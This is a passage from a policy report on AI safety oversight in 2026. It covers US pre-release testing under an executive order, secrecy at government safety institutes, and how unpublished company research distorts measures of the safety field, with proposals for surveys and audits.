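Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that an earlier draft of the June executive order gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its release, rather than the final 30, but Trump cancelled the signing because he feared the order would slow American companies down. The final text rules out using its voluntary testing scheme to create a mandatory licence. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, the Treasury,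 the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency were to design the scheme and a classified test to decide which models it covered. They only had to consult NIST, the US centre's parent body.

The following week, the Wall Street Journal reported that White House officials had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out the order. Officials had also made it take down the announcement of the May agreements, according to the Journal's story, which Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. But the centre later posted an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, and it is still consulting on guidance for testers. If it publishes results for Chinese models and withholds them for American ones, its public record will be lopsided.

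The Commerce Department suspended Fable 5 on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order. It used export controls that also covered Mythos, and both models were unavailable for 19 days. OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a licensing system in all but name. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that no company can treat a government request as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches a similar conclusion. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been justified. His main objection is that the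 president could use the same power secretly to help a favoured company or punish a critic.

According to Just Security, a compulsory permit system would need a legal basis, which the order doesn't provide, and courts would quickly block one without it. This limits the government's formal power, but the limit may matter less in practice if companies would rather comply than sue.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration finished the testing framework by early August but has not published it. The framework does not require the government or the companies to publish the results or disclose which companies took part. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in November the administration refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite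 an agreement reached in September.

Secrecy about the tests themselves can be reasonable, since a detailed account of a model's hacking abilities could help criminals. But De Mooy argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that the government could publish the thresholds and keep the methods classified. It did this for decades with encryption, where exporters could look up the key length that triggered controls.

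The secrecy could also affect Britain. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing their models with other governments. If it does, the British institute could lose early access to the most important American models, however large its budget.

### A permanent task or a passing concern?

Governments now appear to treat safety testing as a permanent task. The British institute has outlasted the government that founded it. The American centre survived when Trump dismantled Biden's other safety efforts, and the Trump administration later expanded pre-release testing. New institutes are still appearing. Germany decided in June 2026 to establish one, according to LawAI, a legal research group. Australia has an institute that works with the British one.

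Congress may also make the US centre more permanent. A House committee unanimously approved a bill, H.R. 9363, that would establish the centre in law and provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million. OpenAI has asked for it to have more money and responsibility. Support from both parties and a leading developer makes abolition less likely, although a company that wanted only weak oversight might prefer a small technical agency to the security services.

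Most of the evidence that institutes follow political attention comes from Washington. After the White House hardened its policy in response to Mythos, the security agencies gained influence and the centre lost it. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, leaving the head of NIST as acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Some observers think this could bring the centre more prominence and money, but critics fear that officials could soften its findings to suit the AI industry.

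In the United States, testing looks more secure than the body set up to do it. The executive order requires a way of measuring when a model's cyber capabilities become dangerous, and NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* considers this the groundwork for a workable mandatory system. A future government could build on that even if it closed the centre. But the scheme mainly covers hacking, and security agencies have less reason than a research institute to study problems such as models that deceive their users.

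One weakness of the British institute is that it still depends on companies' consent. If a developer refused to share its next model, the institute couldn't force it to. American companies have had less freedom to refuse since June, but the pressure on them depends on officials' discretion, which a new president could use differently or not at all. The European Commission has the firmest legal position of the three, but it has held its enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short to show how it will use them.

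### Why counting institutes says little

A count of institutes would show one in the United States in every year from 2023 to 2026. It would not reflect the two name changes, the loss of two directors in 2026, the limits on publication or the shift of influence to the security agencies. Nor would it reflect an improvement, such as Congress doubling the budget.

Small institutes can also inflate the count. If ten countries each opened an office with five staff, the count would rise by ten, but the offices would employ only fifty people in total, as many as McAleese estimated for the British institute's technical work alone. They would probably also struggle to get early access to models, because companies have little reason to share secrets with every small office.

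Comparing a few facts about each body would be much more informative. Its budget and technical staff determine how much testing it can do, and its legal powers determine whether a company can refuse. It also matters whether closing the body would take a vote in parliament or only a minister's decision, and whether it can publish a result that its own government dislikes. By these standards, the British institute is strong in funding and published research but has weak legal powers, while the EU's AI Office has stronger legal powers than the British institute or the US centre. The US centre had agreements with all five main American developers in May 2026, but a month later it needed the White House's permission to publish its findings.

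## How does unpublished company research distort each measure?

Frontier companies do a lot of AI safety research and publish only part of it. Outsiders use the published part to judge how many people work on safety, what they have found and which methods companies use, so a change in what companies publish can look like a change in the field. No frontier company seems to have published its disclosure rate, the share of its research that it makes public, and outsiders can't calculate it without knowing how much research is unpublished.

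### What companies keep back, and why

The best-documented case is Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had tightened its rules on publishing. The story relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, describes a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Researchers found it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in Google's products or give away valuable techniques. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research.

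*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found signs of a general fall in public AI research between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. DeepMind's research and engineering staff have grown by about 27% a year since 2022, according to Zeki Data, a firm that tracks AI workers using public information. A falling disclosure rate would explain why DeepMind published fewer papers while its staff grew. But DeepMind was also changing from a research lab into the developer of a product, Gemini, and people who build products tend to write fewer papers.

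The main public dispute at OpenAI is about economic research. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reports that four people told Wired the company had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's possible harm to the economy. They said this had contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team. OpenAI said it had only widened the team's scope. Tom Cunningham, one of those who left, now works at METR. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* notes that Miles Brundage, the former head of policy research, also complained when he left in 2024 that it had become hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him.

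Economic research isn't technical AI safety, and most of these sources are anonymous. But their account resembles what former OpenAI staff told Transformer about reviews of safety papers, so the problem probably isn't confined to one team.

Companies can also have good reasons for secrecy. OpenAI's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), allows the company to redact or summarise test results to protect intellectual property or safety. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would at first give only trusted testers access to the strongest cyber capabilities of its Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Publishing a detailed paper on how to bring out those capabilities could have undermined that restriction.

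Companies also withhold records of how people use their chatbots because the records can reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation and could be used as evidence against them in lawsuits. *Real-World Gaps* calls this secrecy an economically rational response to competition and the threat of litigation.

The effect on the public record depends on why a company withholds research. Commercial secrecy mainly hides work that makes models more capable, so safety looks like a bigger part of the company's research than it is. Companies that fear lawsuits or bad publicity withhold unwelcome findings, which makes their products look safer. Withholding research for security reasons can hide a dangerous capability or the safeguard against it.

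### What companies publish anyway

Companies still publish a lot of safety research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, 2024) found 80 relevant papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Google DeepMind's long paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) came out in the same month as the Financial Times story about the company's restrictions on publishing.

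Some of this work is unflattering or sensitive. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 model better aligned than its own. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described improved attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use, which presumably made publication easier.

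So the disclosure rate for safety research is well above zero and probably higher than the rate for research on making frontier models more capable. A lack of papers on a topic is harder to interpret. Delaney found no papers from the three companies specifically on multi-agent safety, which deals with risks from interactions between AI systems. The companies might have ignored the subject or kept their work internal. Delaney therefore also considered their incentives to study each topic.

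### The arithmetic of disclosure

Published work equals real work multiplied by the disclosure rate. The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates for any company. Suppose a company's safety research grows by 40% while its disclosure rate falls:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Real work | 100 units | 140 units |
| Disclosure rate | 60% | 40% |
| Published work | 60 units | 56 units |

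Anyone counting papers would see a 7% decline. To keep its published output at 60 units, the company would have had to publish at least 43% of its work in the second year.

A delay can cause a similar error even if the company eventually publishes everything. Suppose a company publishes ten papers a month and introduces a six-month embargo on 1 January. Nothing appears until July, so the count drops from 120 papers to 60 that year and returns to 120 the next, although the researchers have worked at the same pace throughout.

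Different disclosure rates for different subjects distort the mix of research. Suppose safety is 10% of a company's research, and the company publishes half of its safety work but only 5% of everything else:

| | Real work | Disclosure rate | Published work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 10 units | 50% | 5 units |
| Everything else | 90 units | 5% | 4.5 units |
| Total | 100 units | 9.5% | 9.5 units |

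Safety makes up 5 of the 9.5 published units, or about 53%, more than five times its real share.

The ratio of safety to other work in a company's publications is the real ratio multiplied by the ratio of the two disclosure rates. Here that is 1/9 × 10, or 10/9, which makes safety 53% of the publications. A company with the same mix of research that publishes 10% of its safety work and 1% of the rest would also have a 53% share, so a high share doesn't indicate that a company is open about safety.

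Safety's share of publications can also change while the company's research stays the same. If the company starts publishing 10% of its other work, that adds another 4.5 units and lowers the share from 53% to 36%. A critic could accuse the company of abandoning safety when it had only published more of its other research.

### What happened when someone tried to measure the safety share

In January 2026 Lennart Finke tried to measure how much of three companies' research concerns safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* covers 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023.

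Finke collected the titles and dates and gave the titles to one of Google's Gemini models, which estimated the probabilities that each work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded the safety probability to a yes or no, then fitted a curve for each company to estimate how the share of work about safety had changed over time.

Safety's share of research output was rising at OpenAI and rising slightly at Google DeepMind, but at Anthropic it showed a "very robust downwards trend". Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company dates mostly from 2023, and that someone judging by current output might rank it equal to OpenAI.

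A reader then pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had left out. Finke accepted this, published the classifications and planned a second version. Leaving out the blog could greatly lower the measured share of safety posts. For example, if Anthropic's main research page had 20 posts in a year, 8 of them about safety, the share would be 40%. Including another 12 safety posts from the alignment blog would raise it to 63%. If Anthropic gradually moved its safety posts to that blog, Finke's data would show a decline in the safety share even if the company was publishing more about safety than ever.

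Finke suggested another explanation, that the people who build products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had simply become more vocal. That would lower safety's share just as in the example above, where it dropped from 53% to 36%.

Comparisons between the three companies are even weaker. One commenter noted that Google DeepMind does a lot of scientific research unrelated to Gemini and can publish it without helping its rivals, which lowers the safety share of its publications. OpenAI averaged about six blog posts a year, so reclassifying one post would change an average year's share by about 17 percentage points. Finke warned that a blog post and a paper are not equivalent units, and that the companies' confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did.

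The same commenter raised the most serious objection, arguing that the important question was what fraction of work on frontier language models concerns safety. Companies publish little of that work. Finke asked whether filtering the public data by topic would help, and expected successful results to appear after about six months. The commenter replied that frontier companies rarely share any research that improves their best models, though many are still good about publishing commercially useful safety work.

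If the commenter is right, improving the classifier won't fix the problem, because the missing papers would make up most of the denominator. Finke said the study accurately measured something whose connection to its intended target was doubtful. That seems fair, and Anthropic's downward trend is better evidence about its main website than about its research.

Larger datasets have gaps too. *Real-World Gaps* used OpenAlex, a public index of research, but collected Anthropic's papers from the company's website because OpenAlex contained none. The resulting dataset still missed the main version of OpenAI's paper on human feedback by Ouyang and colleagues. That paper had about 13,000 citations, almost three-quarters as many as all the OpenAI papers in the dataset combined.

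### How the six measures go wrong

Companies' headcounts are probably too low, because McAleese's estimates relied partly on published work. If disclosure is also falling, the field will seem to grow more slowly than it does. The bias is worst when comparing companies with different disclosure rates. Counts based on LinkedIn avoid some of this bias.

Secrecy may also affect where people work. According to Nolan, DeepMind accounted for 49% of research and advanced-engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but 18.6% in 2025–26. Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive. The rules are unlikely to be the main cause, since rivals also offered large sums and shares that could soar in value. But if researchers who want to publish leave, a company's disclosure rate could fall further.

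Estimates of total budgets are too low because they include most large grants but hardly any company spending. The effect on the trend is unknown. If grants triple from $500 million to $1.5 billion while uncounted company spending doubles from $1 billion to $2 billion, total spending rises 2.3-fold, less than the threefold rise in grants. If company spending quadruples instead, total spending rises 3.7-fold. Leaving out companies also makes the field look more dependent on Coefficient Giving than it is, although money that a company spends on its own staff does little for independent researchers.

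Stock-market listings alone won't show what share of a company's research and development spending goes to safety. Companies listed in the United States report their total research and development expense, but that figure doesn't separate out safety work. OpenAI's planned listing would therefore provide a better figure for its total spending, but not for its safety spending.

Fellowships are the least affected, because the programmes themselves count their fellows. Placement is harder to measure when a former fellow takes a vaguely titled job at a frontier company and publishes nothing. An evaluator who assumes that the person works on safety may overstate the placement rate, and one who requires published evidence may understate it, so the direction of the error is unknown. If productivity is judged by publications, programmes whose alumni join nonprofits will also seem more productive than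 those whose alumni join companies. The funder's unpublished evaluations of MATS are a separate gap, unrelated to company secrecy.

Outsiders probably undercount the techniques used in deployed systems, because companies don't describe everything they use. *Real-World Gaps* found only four papers on moderation and filtering practices in its dataset, which runs to March 2025, although companies rely heavily on both. In the opposite direction, outsiders may overestimate how well the techniques work, because companies have less reason to publish failures.

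Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, found that companies rarely test a model both before and after adding safeguards. Suppose a model with safeguards helps with 2% of dangerous requests. The safeguards made a large difference if it helped with 60% before they were added, but little if it helped with 3%. A reader who sees only the 2% can't tell which is true. Bowen and colleagues also found that companies' test methods weren't standardised and that their published results were often too vague to inform policy.

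Adoption of safeguards can seem to jump after a disclosure law passes, because companies may start describing safeguards they have used for years. Comparisons between companies are distorted in an unknown direction, since a more open company reveals both more safeguards and more failures. Lists based on system cards may also leave out models that companies use only internally, a gap that has prompted proposals such as *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026).

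Policy citations undercount companies' influence because officials can't cite unpublished papers and citation databases can't track private briefings. This makes nonprofits and universities, which usually want their work to be read, look more influential by comparison. Because citations take time to accumulate, a fall in disclosure in 2025 may not show up in policy documents until years later.

Selective publication can also bias the research that officials cite. The eWeek article mentions insiders' suspicion that OpenAI prefers positive economic findings, such as a report that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day. If OpenAI also has estimates of job losses and doesn't publish them, an official who searches the literature honestly will find only the time savings.

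Company secrecy doesn't change the number of government safety institutes, but it makes them appear to do less work than they do, because they test models under confidential agreements. The US centre now needs the White House's permission to publish, so it will look less active than the British institute even in months when the US centre runs more tests. It is unknown whether the published findings are too reassuring or too alarming, because companies may resist the release of damaging results, but institutes may also choose to publish their most striking ones.

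| Measure | Main cause of distortion | Level | Trend | Comparison between organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Outsiders find staff through published work | Too low for companies | Too slow if disclosure is falling | Favours companies that publish more |
| Budgets | Companies don't report safety spending | Too low | Unknown | Exaggerates the role of grant funders |
| Fellowships | Outsiders can't see what alumni do at companies | Accurate for fellows, unknown for placements | Unknown for placements | Favours programmes whose alumni publish |
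| Techniques in use | Companies choose what to describe | Too few techniques, but they probably look too effective | Can jump when disclosure rules change | Unknown |
| Policy uptake | Officials can't cite unpublished work | Too low for companies | Too slow if disclosure is falling, after a delay | Favours nonprofits and universities |
| Government institutes | Confidential testing | Accurate for the number of institutes, too low for their work | Depends on governments' publication rules | Favours institutes that are free to publish |

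### How official statistics count secret research

Governments have counted secret company research for decades. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), a guide from an organisation of mostly rich countries, sets out common rules for statistics on research and development (R&D). To count as R&D, work must be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible, but it doesn't have to succeed or be made public. The manual expects companies to protect their results by secrecy or other means, and calls only for them to record the results so that other researchers in the business can use them.

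The manual therefore measures research by what goes into it, mainly staff time and money. It defines a full-time equivalent as the hours someone spends on R&D divided by normal full-time hours over the same period. An employee who spends 30% of the year on R&D counts as 0.3, and nobody can count as more than one. Applied to safety research, this rule would include engineers who work on it one day a week, whom McAleese's count leaves out.

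R&D is also concentrated in a few organisations, so the OECD advises statisticians to survey all the largest performers and only a sample of the rest.

The US government has surveyed business R&D since 1953. For 2023 it sent questionnaires to 46,000 of the roughly 1.2 million companies in scope, according to NCSES, the federal statistics centre that runs the survey with the Census Bureau. Companies that do a lot of R&D are always in the sample. By law, companies must reply, and the bureau must not release answers in a form that could identify them.

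The U.S. Census Bureau's *2024 Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey* (2024) already comes close to what a safety survey would need. It asks each company for its R&D costs, the full-time equivalents of its R&D staff, and the percentage of its domestic R&D spending that went on artificial intelligence. NSF's *New report shows China science enterprise on the rise* puts AI at $37 billion, or 5% of US business R&D, in 2022, based on such answers. The survey could add a question about how much of the AI spending was for safety.

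Despite legal compulsion and confidentiality, only 71% of companies responded for 2023. Statisticians can partly correct for this by giving more weight to the companies that did reply, but that would work badly for AI safety, because no other company is a good substitute for Anthropic. Some AI figures already depend heavily on such corrections. NCSES's *Companies with domestic R&D paid for by the company and others* estimates that computer systems design companies did about $1.4 billion of AI research in 2022, and flags that more than half of the estimate comes from filling in or reweighting for missing answers.

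Companies can also change what they count as R&D. In the 2023 survey, some stopped including spending that didn't meet the official definition, and NCSES did not revise the earlier years to match. NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion* reports growth of 4.4% that year, but growth would have been higher if those companies had kept counting that spending. This inconsistency arose even though R&D has had an official definition for more than half a century, so we should expect much bigger ones in the first few years of a survey about AI safety.

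The data also come out late. NCSES scheduled its next release after the 2023 figures for October 2026, so the newest annual data can be almost two years old. A company whose safety team doubled every year would by then have about three and a half times as many safety staff as the data showed.

### What a safety version would have to define

Work that makes a model both safer and more useful is the hardest to classify, because companies can choose whether to count it as safety research. A questionnaire could ask for three amounts: work mainly for safety, work that serves both purposes, and everything else. Analysts could then count the dual-purpose work the same way for every company.

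A safety survey also needs a rule for testing. The US survey excludes routine product testing unless it is an integral part of an R&D project. Inventing a new test for deception would count as R&D, but running an established test on every new model might not. A safety survey should probably count both but report them separately, since inventing tests adds to knowledge and running them protects users.

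The US questionnaire also has no separate line for computing power. It divides costs into categories such as salaries, materials, leased equipment and purchased services, so two companies could report the same use of chips in different places, depending on whether they owned or rented them. A safety version would need a separate line for computing, preferably measured in hours on a specified type of chip as well as in dollars, so that a price rise wouldn't look like extra research.

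The count could miss an entire team because of where the team works. The US survey covers a company's majority-owned subsidiaries around the world, but its AI question applies only to R&D done in the United States. The count would therefore leave out safety research at Google DeepMind's London offices unless the question also covered foreign work or Britain ran a matching survey. The US survey also excludes nonprofits and companies with fewer than ten employees, so a full count would need separate data on METR, Redwood Research and the smallest start-ups.

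Researchers running a safety survey could also ask each company how many research projects it finished in the year and how many of those it had published or planned to publish. The answers would give analysts a direct but rough estimate of the disclosure rate, which they could use to correct publication counts.

Confidentiality would limit what the public could learn from official statistics. In 2021 large companies did 89% of US business research on AI, according to NCSES's *Artificial Intelligence in the Business Sector*, and frontier safety research is probably even more concentrated. If only two companies did such research and the government published their combined spending, each could subtract its own figure to learn the other's. With four or five companies the total would be safer to publish, but a single dominant company might still be easy to identify. Official statistics could therefore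 correct estimates of the field's total headcount and spending, and of how both change over time, but they couldn't show which company spends the most on safety. Approved researchers can apply to use individual companies' answers in secure government data centres, but they must protect the companies' confidentiality too.

### Audits and voluntary surveys

An outside auditor with access to payrolls, computing records and unpublished papers could check claims that a questionnaire cannot verify. The auditor could test whether the people a company calls safety staff actually work on safety, and whether the company withholds bad results, which counts of staff or spending would not reveal. Suppose a company finishes 50 studies of its safeguards and publishes 20, of which 15 found that the safeguard worked. If only 10 of the other 30 found the same, the published success rate is 75%, but the rate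 across all 50 studies is 50%.

The company being audited usually pays the auditor, and it may control what the public sees. OpenAI promises in its framework to summarise security audits publicly, but a summary can leave out the most useful numbers. Auditors may also use different definitions, so their reports may not be comparable.

Legal protection might make companies more willing to open their records. *Real-World Gaps* proposes tiered access to data on deployed models. Approved academics would see limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. Companies that took part would get some protection from lawsuits, as banks do when they report suspicious transactions. The same arrangement could cover unpublished safety research. Bowen and colleagues want the law to require companies to give certain test results to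 approved government bodies, which would inform officials but wouldn't necessarily add to the public record.

Voluntary surveys are cheaper and faster, and they can name the companies, but a company can refuse to answer the most important questions. When the Future of Life Institute asked companies for their safety headcount, only one gave a figure. Companies with large safety teams also have more reason to reply, so an average of the answers would probably be too high. Legislators could instead extend existing disclosure laws, which focus on risks and incidents, to require each large developer to report a few figures on safety staff and computing.

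A compulsory survey would be best for measuring the size of the field, while audits would be better for comparing companies and checking their claims. The two could be combined if auditors used the survey's definitions and checked the answers of the few largest companies. Six companies have agreed under the White House accord to hire auditors, who could do this work. However, under the accord these auditors report to a committee of each company's board, so the public would see the figures only if the companies chose to release them.
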